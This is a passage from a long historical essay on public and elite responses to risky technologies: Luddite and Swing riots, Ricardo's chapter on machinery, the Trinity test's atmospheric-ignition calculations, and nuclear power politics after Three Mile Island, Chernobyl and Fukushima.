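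That comparison does not prove that machines caused riots. Some third factor might have encouraged both, or farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that influenced where farmers installed machines but had no other connection with rioting, and chose soil type. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and farmers grew less of it on Britain's heavy clay. If clay affected riots only by discouraging threshing machines, then the machines must explain the difference in riots between clay parishes and others.

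With other parish characteristics held constant, a parish entirely on heavy soil had about 0.033 fewer recorded machines and about 0.21 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. Dividing the second number by the first gives roughly 6.5 extra riots per machine. Simply comparing parishes by their number of machines, with the same characteristics held constant, gives only 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots per machine. The average parish had 0.31 riots.

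The larger figure is probably too high, because the records miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had ever had one advertised. If the records include about one machine in nine everywhere, the true difference in machines between clay and other parishes is nine times the recorded one, and the effect falls to about 0.7 riots per actual machine. This correction is rough, but 0.7 is still more than twice the parish average.

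Some evidence supports the main assumption, that soil affected unrest only through the use of machines. Parishes with more clay had no less unrest before 1830, and they were similar to other parishes in population density, poor relief and the share of people in farm work. However, a bad year for wheat could still have angered labourers in wheat parishes for reasons unrelated to machines. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

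The association between machines and riots was also about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby, where labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more land. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method had too little statistical power in the smaller groups and they had to use simple comparisons instead.

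The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. An earlier draft of the study, also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the riot areas. The published article does not repeat that finding, so the finding is weak evidence that the labourers won anything lasting.

### The promise that everybody would gain

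Defenders of machinery argued that it would enrich the whole country. The National Archives' *Fellow Weavers*, a handbill printed in Manchester in March 1812 and signed "An Old Weaver", made this case directly to workers. It argued that cheap thread made cheap cloth, which sold more widely and so created more work for spinners and weavers. Another benefit, it claimed, was that small children could now earn their keep. It compared objectors to Thames ferrymen rioting against a new bridge: "When all but a few receive benefit, what right have those few to complain?" D'Alembert had at least wanted the state to compensate families who lost a child to inoculation, but the handbill proposed nothing for people in the ferrymen's position.

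The economist David Ricardo had long held a more careful version of this view. He thought a machine might displace stocking-makers, but the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owner would use it to hire people to make something else. Workers would keep their wages and pay less for goods. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it he withdrew his claim about workers and explained his mistake with an example.

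A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to pay workers for the year. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him a profit of £2,000. The next year he sets half the workers to building a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of necessities. He consumes his usual £2,000, leaving £5,500 for wages. His capital and profit are unchanged, but the fund for wages has fallen by 58 percent.

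Ricardo distinguished "gross" produce, the whole output, from "net" produce, which includes the capitalist's profit. He argued that employment depends on gross produce but owners care about net produce, so a machine can be worth installing even when it reduces the total available to support workers. He concluded that labourers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error", which contradicted what the Lord Chancellor had told the Lords nine years earlier.

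He still opposed discouraging machines. His example assumed a sudden invention, but he argued that real inventions arrived gradually and were mostly funded by new savings rather than by money already paying wages. Cheaper goods would also help owners save and eventually hire more people. And if one country refused machinery, capital would move abroad and employ nobody at home. These arguments did not address how a cropper would live in the meantime.

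Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) attributes Ricardo's change of mind about machinery to the collapse of weavers' wages. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) calls this only the likely cause. The weaker claim is safer, because Ricardo argued from invented figures in his chapter on machinery, not from the weavers' experience. Handloom weavers gained at first from mechanical spinning, which made their yarn cheap, but lost when factories mechanised weaving too. Cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, yet weavers' real wages did not rise for decades.

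Estimates for workers in general are somewhat better. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that output per British worker grew by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by about 12 percent. After 1840, wages rose faster than output. Gregory Clark, using different price data, has found larger and earlier real wage gains. On Allen's figures, the promise of general enrichment came true, but a man who was twenty in 1812 was nearly fifty before wages began to catch up. Acemoglu and Johnson draw a parallel with present fears of job loss from AI. They argue that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks for workers or enough hiring in related industries, and that wages are unlikely to rise where workers cannot press for a share of the gains.

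### Owen's villages and Marx's distinction

Robert Owen, who ran a large cotton mill at New Lanark in Scotland, argued in an 1817 report on relief for the poor that machines had pushed wages below what workers could live on. He thought Britain could give up much of its machinery, let people starve, or make machines assist workers instead of replacing them. He favoured the last, and proposed villages of about a thousand people who would farm and manufacture together. His *Report to the County of Lanark* (1820) described utopian communities whose members would share labour, property and privileges equally.

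Owen wanted these villages to dig their fields with spades instead of ploughing them, because he believed that deep digging gave heavier crops and because it needed many more workers. The second reason fits badly with common ownership. If a village owned its ploughs and shared the harvest, saving labour would give everyone more leisure without putting anyone out of work. Owen's case for the spade therefore depends on the heavier crops. Ricardo told the Commons in 1819 that he was completely at war with Owen's system, though he was willing to let a committee examine spade farming. Owen tried out his social ideas at New Harmony in Indiana from 1825, but the community broke up within about two years.

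Like Owen, Karl Marx wanted common ownership, but he considered Owen utopian for hoping to persuade the rich. In *Capital* (1867), he wrote that workers needed time and experience to distinguish "between machinery and its employment by capital". He argued that a machine by itself could shorten the working day, but that capitalists used it to lengthen the day or cut the payroll.

Marx also thought that common ownership would lead to more machinery. Suppose a machine takes 100 days of labour to build and saves 150. A community that shares its work gains 50 days by building it. But if wages are worth only half of what workers produce, a capitalist would pay the equivalent of 100 days' labour for the machine and save only 75 in wages, so he keeps hiring people. On this reasoning, low pay could keep people doing drudgery that machines would do in a more equal society.

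### Did workers oppose the machines or the division of the gains?

Marx thought the Luddites had yet to learn the difference between a machine and its use, but the Nottinghamshire knitters were already choosing which frames to break based on what the frames made and what their owners paid. The claim that workers objected only to how the gains were distributed is much weaker outside Nottinghamshire. A letter to Thomas Garside, a Stockport manufacturer, threatened to destroy his dressing machines and steam looms, "Let Who Will be the Owners". The Yorkshire croppers wanted the shearing frames gone, and there is no sign that a higher rate for machine-finished cloth would have satisfied them.

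A cropper could argue that he was opposing the destitution that came with the frame. Nobody offered him a share in the frame or a pension, so his opposition doesn't show whether he would have accepted the frame in exchange for either. Threshing machines were also less strongly linked to riots near manufacturing towns, which suggests that people objected more to losing their income than to the machine, although some of the angriest labourers may have moved to the towns.

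These trades stood to lose more than money. Knitters wanted the old price and full-fashioned work protected by custom and law, and many wanted women and untrained workers kept out. The plan to divide profits equally came from Owen, a mill owner, and would not have restored the knitters' standing as skilled men. The Luddites' idea of a good society was the one they believed they had recently lived in, with ranks and fixed prices.

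## The first atomic test and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

On 16 July 1945 American scientists and soldiers exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test they called Trinity. Three years earlier, some of the same scientists had wondered whether such an explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world and kill everyone. They looked into it, concluded that it would not happen, and carried on. Hardly anyone outside the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the bomb, knew that this danger had come up, whereas the Nottinghamshire knitters had known exactly which machines threatened them.

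### What Teller feared

In July 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer met a small group of theorists at Berkeley, California, to discuss bomb design. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists eight of them, including Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller was more interested in fusion, in which light nuclei combine and release energy. He hoped that the heat of a fission bomb would start fusion in a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. This led him to ask what the same heat would do to the nitrogen in the air.

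Nuclei rarely fuse because they are positively charged and repel one another. They must collide at enormous speed, which requires an extremely hot gas. Nitrogen was the main worry because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei break up more easily than those of ordinary oxygen (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Two nitrogen nuclei can turn into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), millions of times the energy an atom gives off in ordinary burning. The fast-moving fragments would heat the surrounding nitrogen, which might react in turn and heat the next layer of air. The group also considered reactions involving hydrogen, which is present in water vapour and the oceans.

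Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday at a lake in Michigan. Compton ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was an expert on how hot gases lose energy as radiation. Wiescher and Langanke date the visit to the summer of 1942. Philip Ball's Nautilus article *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts it in July 1943, but the earlier date fits better because Bethe also remembered the scare happening in 1942.

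### Why the reaction should die out

A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. The hot nuclei share some of their energy with electrons, which give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating more nitrogen.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin worked out the balance in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret August 1946 report known as LA-602. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react when they collide, so the three deliberately chose assumptions that overstated the danger. They treated each nucleus as a target of its full physical size, and did the calculation both with and without electrical repulsion. They also assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV.

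They called the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy production the "safety factor". At a factor of 2, the air would lose energy twice as fast as it produced it, so the reaction would die out. The factor shrank as the temperature rose, but it never fell below 1, even under their exaggerated assumptions. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes their lowest figure, "only about 1.6 just beyond a 10-MeV temperature".

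The figure of 1.6 applies at a temperature of 10 MeV, which is over 100 billion degrees, while Wiescher and Langanke estimate that the air around a real explosion reaches only a few million. The hot region would also have to be large, because the helium nuclei could travel some 57 metres through air and would otherwise escape before heating much nitrogen. Heating the nitrogen in a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take about a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb. The three physicists estimated that at most one percent of a fission bomb's energy would be available for this, so it would take about a hundred million Trinity bombs.

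In a larger hot region, X-rays would also collide with fast electrons and carry off still more energy, by a process related to the one that had won Compton his Nobel Prize. In the abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints in part, the physicists wrote that no self-propagating reaction was "likely to be started". They also called a chain reaction in air impossible even with bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

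They were less confident on their last page. They could not rule out some more complicated way for the reaction to sustain itself, and they noted that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

### What the physicists knew before the test

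LA-602 is dated thirteen months after Trinity, so it does not necessarily show what the scientists knew when they exploded the bomb. They did have earlier calculations. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled working on the problem at Berkeley and finding ignition "incredibly unlikely". He said that this quickly convinced Teller and Oppenheimer, and that Konopinski's more detailed work settled the matter before the test. The project's official historian, David Hawkins, wrote in 1947 that energy loss would exceed production at any temperature.

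The scientists had better evidence for the energy losses than for the energy gains. According to Wiescher, secret wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame supported the estimates of energy lost as radiation. The nitrogen reaction rate was still a theoretical estimate, though probably a safe upper limit, so Wiescher and Langanke think the scientists could not strictly call ignition impossible in 1945. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi, another leading physicist on the project, that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb and had a reason to make it look safe by comparison, but he was also the one who had raised the alarm about ignition.

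Accounts of Fermi's view conflict. Bethe said that Fermi never believed ignition was possible. *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), a critic's article in CounterPunch, cites a later book, *The Precipice*, for the claim that Fermi thought it unlikely but worried that extreme heat might reveal some undiscovered phenomenon. Shortly before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension, and we can infer little from it about the odds Fermi privately gave. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, wrote that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. Bethe worried mainly that a component he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

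### Three in a million

The best-known number in the story first appeared in print in 1959, fourteen years after the test, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an article based on an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. By her account, he had decided to stop the project if the calculations gave more than about three chances in a million that the bomb would destroy the earth, and the result was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) points out the same error in a newspaper report about the physicist Max Tegmark. Some AI executives say their work carries a risk of catastrophe and continue it, and Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of their systems.

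Compton had set a stricter condition than three chances in a million in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. He wrote that he and Oppenheimer had agreed at the lake that the bombs "must never be made" without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. Ball notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat the memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview really took place.

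The figure of just under three in a million reached a wider audience in 1975, when the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley retold Buck's story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. The form of the calculation supports him, since LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss and contains no odds. It is hard to see what wartime calculation could have produced the figure. Compton may have used it to mean "negligible", and Buck may have turned it into a rule. Buck's story is weak evidence that anyone applied such a threshold in 1945.

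But Bethe's answer does not remove probability from the decision. Whether air can burn in this way is a fixed fact of physics, and we now know that it can't. In 1945, however, the scientists had to consider the chance that they had made a mistake, because a proof of impossibility is only as reliable as the people checking it. Suppose, for illustration, that they thought there was a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw in their argument, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the bomb would ignite the air if the argument was flawed. The overall risk would be 1 in 100,000, more than three times Buck's threshold.

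Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations and never considered the question settled. If Bethe was right, one of the project's senior leaders remained uneasy about a danger that its theorists had dismissed. But Compton did not run the test site, and his unease does not show that the people who did were knowingly taking that risk.

### Reasons for going ahead

The participants mainly justified the test by saying that the danger did not exist. Compton said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, so by his own account even avoiding defeat in the war would not have justified a real chance of ignition. Starr's cubic curve, on which people accept more risk for more benefit, does not describe this reasoning.

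The war did affect how long the scientists were willing to keep checking. They feared that Germany would build a bomb first. As the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), a secret German test could have ignited the air as easily as an American one, so stopping work in America would not have made the world safe from Teller's reaction. That argument no longer applied once Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before Trinity. By then the project's leaders wanted a weapon to use against Japan, and President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam. The plutonium bomb was also so complex, according to the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, that Oppenheimer wanted to test it before using it in combat, where the enemy could recover the valuable plutonium if the bomb failed.

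Nobody involved in the project seems to have argued that a more equal or peaceful world was worth a chance of igniting the atmosphere, though utopian ideas played a minor part in it. Leo Szilard, who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic weapons force humanity to form a world government and live in peace.

### Were a few scientists entitled to decide?

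Much of the scientists' conduct was responsible. One of them raised a frightening possibility about his own favourite idea, Oppenheimer took it to his superior, and some of the best physicists in the world worked on it at once. Ord credits them for this and notes that other teams might have dismissed the concern. If their conclusion was sound, there was also no risk that required anyone's consent.

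Ord objects that somebody still had to judge whether the checking was good enough. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the scientists badly wanted the bomb to work, which could have made them too easily satisfied. He says it was arguably not for a single nation, let alone a handful of scientists, to make that judgment for the rest of humanity.

Ord supports his doubts with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Los Alamos scientists expected a yield of 5 megatons but got about three times that, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. Ord argues that when human survival is at stake, the chance of a major error should be below 1 percent, and that this later mistake makes such confidence hard to justify.

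The comparison is a fair warning about experts but a less convincing guide to the actual danger in 1945. A threefold error in the reaction rate would have exceeded the safety margin of 1.6 at 10 MeV, but no available bomb could bring enough air anywhere near that temperature. The lithium mistake is more worrying as an example of experts wrongly leaving out a reaction, because a numerical safety margin doesn't protect against a process that nobody included in the calculation.

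The project could have arranged some independent checks without breaking secrecy. Ord suggests that it could have set up a "red team" to make the strongest case against proceeding, and a separate group to work through the physics without seeing the first group's answer. Waiting for a direct measurement of the nitrogen reaction would have taken far longer, since the accelerator that eventually made it did not start running until 1952.

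Nobody asked the public, and no known record shows that the scientists put the question to Roosevelt or Truman. German leaders did hear of a similar worry, about runaway fission rather than burning nitrogen. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could be controlled with certainty, and getting no final answer. Hitler was not pleased by the idea of ruling a "glowing star", but Ball attributes Germany's failure to pursue the bomb seriously to doubts that it would be ready in time for the war.

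Radioactive fallout was a much more likely danger for people living near the Trinity site. Medical specialists had warned officials about it before the test, as the National Security Archive documents, but nobody warned the surrounding communities. Like the neighbours of inoculated patients in Boston, these residents faced an involuntary risk because of other people's decision. If the bomb had ignited the atmosphere, as Teller first feared it might, everyone on earth would have been in the same position, and no families would have survived to claim the compensation that d'Alembert proposed.

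Trinity is a poor guide to public attitudes because, in wartime, the public had not heard of the risk and so could not accept or refuse it. It is a better guide to how elites behave when they believe only they understand a danger, and some of that behaviour continued in peacetime. In early 1946, before the navy's planned atomic tests in the Pacific, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that even the slightest risk of igniting the ocean seemed very hard to justify. He admitted that he was not a nuclear physicist, and he feared a public backlash against science if the safety argument proved flimsy. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's military head, but the tests went ahead. The admiral in charge assured the public that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the water and would "not destroy gravity".

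The reassurance was correct. In the 1950s, Alexander Zucker and others at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react and found the rate lower than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. For security reasons, officials did not directly tell Zucker why they wanted the measurement.

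## Nuclear power in democracies and in the Soviet Union

After 1945, governments that had built the bomb in secret began to promote a peaceful use of the same physics. A reactor keeps fission at a steady rate and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine. Everyone on the grid gets the electricity, but if the reactor fails badly, radioactive material lands on people nearby or downwind, whether or not they use its power.

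### Two promises of plenty

In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that America would share civilian nuclear technology with other countries, a programme that became Atoms for Peace. The following year Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". But American power companies were unwilling to carry the full risk of an accident, and they held back from building reactors until Congress capped their liability in 1957.

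The Soviet Union promised more from atomic energy than the democracies did. Lenin had defined communism as Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country, and atomic energy seemed to complete the plan. In *Atomic-Powered Communism*, Josephson (1996) describes scientists, planners and party officials who expected to reach communism within their lifetimes, partly through atomic energy. He writes that by the end of the 1950s the average citizen had come to believe this too, and many people wrote to famous physicists with ideas for using atomic power to improve daily life. In *Red Atom*, Josephson recounts plans that included using nuclear explosions to reshape the landscape.

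This is the clearest case so far of a utopian ideal that the public shared, though the enthusiastic Soviet people knew little about the danger. The early nuclear programme exploited forced labour on a massive scale (Guth, Luescher and Richers 2018). In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals, and the government hid the accident for three decades. In *Nuclear power and public opinion*, Vyacheslav Romanov, an official at a Soviet nuclear information institute, counted 151 accidents of varying seriousness in fourteen countries between 1971 and 1985. He admitted in 1990 that even published reports of accidents abroad had made little impression. Neither Soviet experts nor the Soviet public had taken even the worst American accident very seriously.

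### What three accidents did to opinion

That American accident happened in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted but released little radiation. In a 1976 Gallup poll, 45 percent of Americans had opposed building a nuclear plant in their own area. Opposition rose to 60 percent after Three Mile Island and to 73 percent in 1986, after the far worse Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine. Meanwhile, the share with no opinion fell from 13 percent to 4 percent. More than half of the increase in opposition came before Chernobyl, after an accident that killed no one, which fits the earlier finding that nuclear power evokes unusual dread.

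In Finland, where some of the Chernobyl fallout landed, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear energy fell from 35 to 22 percent, and the share with a negative view rose from 32 to 44 percent. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, by the economists Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), cites these figures and notes that there is little systematic polling from the time.

The third accident came in March 2011, when a tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. Makarin and his co-authors note that American support for nuclear energy fell from 62 percent in 2010 to 44 percent in 2016. Fukushima probably explains only part of this decline, since support was still at 57 percent a year after the accident. Most of the fall came later, when oil and gas were becoming cheap and Americans had less reason to want another source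 of energy.

Makarin and his colleagues also compared the yearly change in the number of working reactors before and after Chernobyl in thirty-four countries. In democracies, growth fell by about 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country per year, depending on what else they held constant. In the other countries, it fell by 0.3 at most. They attribute part of the difference to lobbying. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often, especially on close votes. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became more likely to speak against nuclear power.

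The lobbying evidence is plausible, though donors may have sought out politicians who were already changing their minds. The timing is a bigger problem, because reactors take years to build and the number that opened in 1987 depended mainly on orders from the 1970s. Costs had risen and demand for electricity had slowed, and American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Chernobyl made it harder to resume ordering, but it can't have caused a halt that began more than a decade earlier.

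Makarin and his colleagues estimate that the slowdown in reactor construction also led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, because countries burned more fossil fuel and people breathed the smoke. They warn against taking the figure literally, and it depends on how much of the slowdown was due to Chernobyl, which is uncertain. Still, people who feared reactors rarely weighed their risks against the ordinary deaths from coal.

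### Four national votes

Three European democracies put nuclear power directly to their voters.

| Vote | Subject | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Starting the finished plant at Zwentendorf | 50.5% against | The plant never ran, and parliament banned nuclear power |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Three versions of a phase-out | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% | Parliament chose 2010 as the end date, then abandoned it |
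| Italy, November 1987 | Repealing three laws that helped the nuclear industry | 72% to 81% for repeal | Italy had closed all its plants by 1990 |
| Italy, June 2011 | Repealing a law that allowed new plants | 94% for repeal | The government gave up its plans |

Austrians rejected a reactor by referendum before the accident at Three Mile Island, so their opposition did not depend on a famous accident. The margin was under 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote against the plant whatever they thought of its safety.

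Sweden's ballot had the same defect as the forced-choice polls in the imaginary seawater-fuel town. All three options promised to end nuclear power eventually, so nobody could vote to keep it permanently. The first two would let Sweden go from six working reactors to twelve and run them for their useful lives, while the third would close the existing six within ten years. The result can be counted as 58 percent in favour of running twelve reactors or as 97 percent in favour of eventually giving up nuclear power.

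The second Swedish option differed from the first mainly in calling for public ownership of major power stations, and it won twice as many votes. Public ownership might make people more willing to accept a risky technology, but many voters may simply have followed their party. The Social Democrats, the largest party, backed the second option, and the conservatives backed the first.

The Italian votes were more lopsided, and both came soon after a disaster. The 1987 vote included questions on the government's power to choose a site over local objections and on its payments to towns that hosted plants, but none on closing the existing plants. So Italians were voting partly on who should decide. In 2011 they voted three months after Fukushima, on the same day as a referendum on legal privileges for Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi, which helped bring out his opponents.

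### Why France built and Germany closed

France had little oil or gas of its own when oil prices quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. In March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a huge nuclear programme without a vote in parliament. A single state-owned company, EDF, ordered reactors in large batches of the same design, and within about fifteen years they supplied most of the country's electricity.

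Nuclear power met opposition in France. In 1977 a police grenade killed a man at a protest against a reactor at Creys-Malville. Residents of Plogoff, in Brittany, fought a planned plant until François Mitterrand cancelled it after becoming president in 1981, but he kept most of the rest of the programme. The large parties and the main union at EDF supported nuclear power, and France's voting system gave small parties few seats.

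West Germany had plenty of coal, and opponents of nuclear power there had more ways to stop a plant. State governments issued the licences, and citizens could challenge them in court. At Wyhl, in the south-west, winegrowers and students occupied a building site in 1975, a court halted the work, and the utility never built the plant. Under proportional representation, the Green Party entered the national parliament in 1983 with under 6 percent of the vote. By 1998 the Greens were in government, and they negotiated a gradual phase-out with the power companies.

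Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the life of Germany's nuclear plants in 2010. She reversed herself within days of the Fukushima accident, shortly before a state election that the Greens won. Parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor, and the last three shut in April 2023. By then public opinion had turned again. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59 percent of Germans thought the closure was wrong and 34 percent thought it right.

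Differences in public opinion do not explain French and German nuclear policies well. In June 2011, the French pollster Ifop found that 62 percent of French people wanted to give up nuclear power over 25 or 30 years, and another 15 percent wanted to do so quickly. France nevertheless kept its reactors, while Germany closed its last ones even though most Germans wanted to keep them. In both countries, earlier decisions by elites mattered more than current public opinion. France had already built a system that would be very expensive to replace, and German companies had spent a decade preparing to close their reactors.

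### What the RBMK reactor lacked

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a type that operated only in the Soviet Union. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised account by its safety advisers, describes several weaknesses that reinforced one another.

A chain reaction in such a reactor depends on neutrons slowed by a material called a moderator. In most Western reactors the cooling water is also the moderator, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. The RBMK used graphite as its moderator, and its cooling water mainly absorbed neutrons. When that water turned to steam, more neutrons were free to split atoms, so the power could rise and the extra heat could make more steam. Fixed absorbers in a new core counteracted this effect, but the designers let operators remove them as the fuel aged.

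Control rods are meant to stop a runaway reaction by absorbing neutrons. In the RBMK, most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and when a rod was fully raised, water filled the space below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core before the absorber arrived. An emergency shutdown could therefore increase power at the bottom of the core for the first few of the 18 seconds that full insertion took.

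Operators could reduce this danger by keeping enough control rods partly inserted, but checking that margin was inconvenient because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took ten to fifteen minutes. No automatic system shut the reactor down when the margin became too small, and the operators thought the margin mattered only for spreading the power evenly.

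According to the American laboratory PNNL, the reactor also lacked full containment, the steel and concrete shell that held in almost all the radiation at Three Mile Island. An RBMK had separate strong compartments around parts of its cooling system, but the space around the core could take the steam from only about two burst fuel channels, out of more than 1,600. If many more burst, the pressure would lift the 2,000-tonne lid and tear open the remaining channels.

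The Soviet Union had practical reasons for choosing the RBMK. The country's preferred reactor, the VVER, needed a large steel pressure vessel that only one factory could make well enough. Builders could assemble an RBMK on site from parts that other suppliers already made, and each one produced 1,000 megawatts, far more than the VVERs of the time. Some engineers also thought the RBMK was safer, because an accident seemed unlikely to affect many of its separate channels at once. A full shell around such a large core and the refuelling machine above it would have made the plant much more expensive and slower to build.

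These reasons make the original choice understandable, but they do not excuse leaving the faults in place. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered in 1983 that lowering the control rods could raise the power. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but he made none. An accident at Leningrad in 1975 had already revealed related weaknesses, but the secrecy that kept the public calm meant that nobody explained its causes to the staff at Chernobyl.

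### The accident and the first explanation

Early on 26 April 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down. The reactor's output had dropped far below the planned level, and they had raised nearly all the control rods to bring it back up. As the pumps slowed, steam in the core increased. The operators then ordered an emergency shutdown, and the falling rods were probably the final trigger for the power surge that destroyed the reactor, though the IAEA's advisers do not claim to know exactly what started it.

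About thirty workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl accident, and estimates of later cancer deaths range from a few thousand to tens of thousands. Soviet authorities waited thirty-six hours before telling local people. About 70 percent of the fallout landed in Belarus, which had no nuclear power station and in 1991 spent 22 percent of its national budget on dealing with the consequences. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the worldwide cost of clean-up and compensation at nearly a trillion dollars.

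At an international meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts blamed the accident on operators who had broken rules. They conceded that the reactor was hard to manage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, but did not mention the fault in the control rods. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible, and many Western nuclear professionals repeated it, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It suited them to blame Chernobyl on bad Soviet operators and an odd Soviet reactor.

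In 1992 the advisers changed their view and concluded that some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. They still criticised the crew for improvising when the test went wrong, but they put more of the blame on the design and on a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production. A Soviet commission had already gone further, finding that when designers had to choose between shutting a unit down for safety and keeping it running, they usually chose to keep it running and relied on the operator to act as the safety system.

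### When Soviet citizens could object

Soviet leaders at first intended to continue expanding nuclear power. But Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness, was making it possible to criticise the government in public, and by December 1987 the CIA's *The Chernobyl' Accident* (1987) had concluded that nuclear policy was a significant public issue. The government then abandoned a half-built plant at Krasnodar, on which it had spent the equivalent of $43 million, because residents firmly opposed it. Time's *Pulling the Plug On a Nuke* reported protests in about two dozen other places.

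In 1989, the environmental group Green World helped organise demonstrations in Kiev that drew tens of thousands of people. According to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*, the movement then backed candidates in the newly free local elections, and in 1990 Ukraine's parliament declared a five-year moratorium on building reactors. By then, Romanov reported, the Soviet government had revoked plans for 45 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, more than the 36 gigawatts it had in operation. Only 14 percent of Russians approved of developing nuclear energy in 1990.

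The political scientist Jane Dawson interviewed activists across the region and argues in *Eco-Nationalism* (1996) that anti-nuclear protest was mainly a substitute for nationalism, rather than a long-held fear of reactors that people could now express. People could demand that Moscow stop building reactors on their land before they could safely demand independence.

Lithuania is Dawson's best example. A group called Zemyna formed in 1987 to stop the expansion of the Ignalina nuclear plant, which had the same type of reactor as Chernobyl, and several of its members became leaders of the independence movement. Opposition to the plant faded after independence. Baltic Worlds' *The country of mountains of black ash* (2008), a review of Dawson's book, describes how Lithuanians came to defend the plant against the European Union, which wanted it shut. Most of those who voted in a 2008 referendum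 chose to keep it running.

Dawson's argument explains why the movement collapsed so quickly, but it probably understates people's fear. Activists may have used Chernobyl for national ends, but the issue helped them only because so many people were frightened. The need for electricity also changed minds. Armenia closed its plant after the earthquake of December 1988, went through several winters with only a few hours of electricity a day, and restarted one reactor in 1995. Ukraine ended its moratorium early, in 1993, during an energy crisis.

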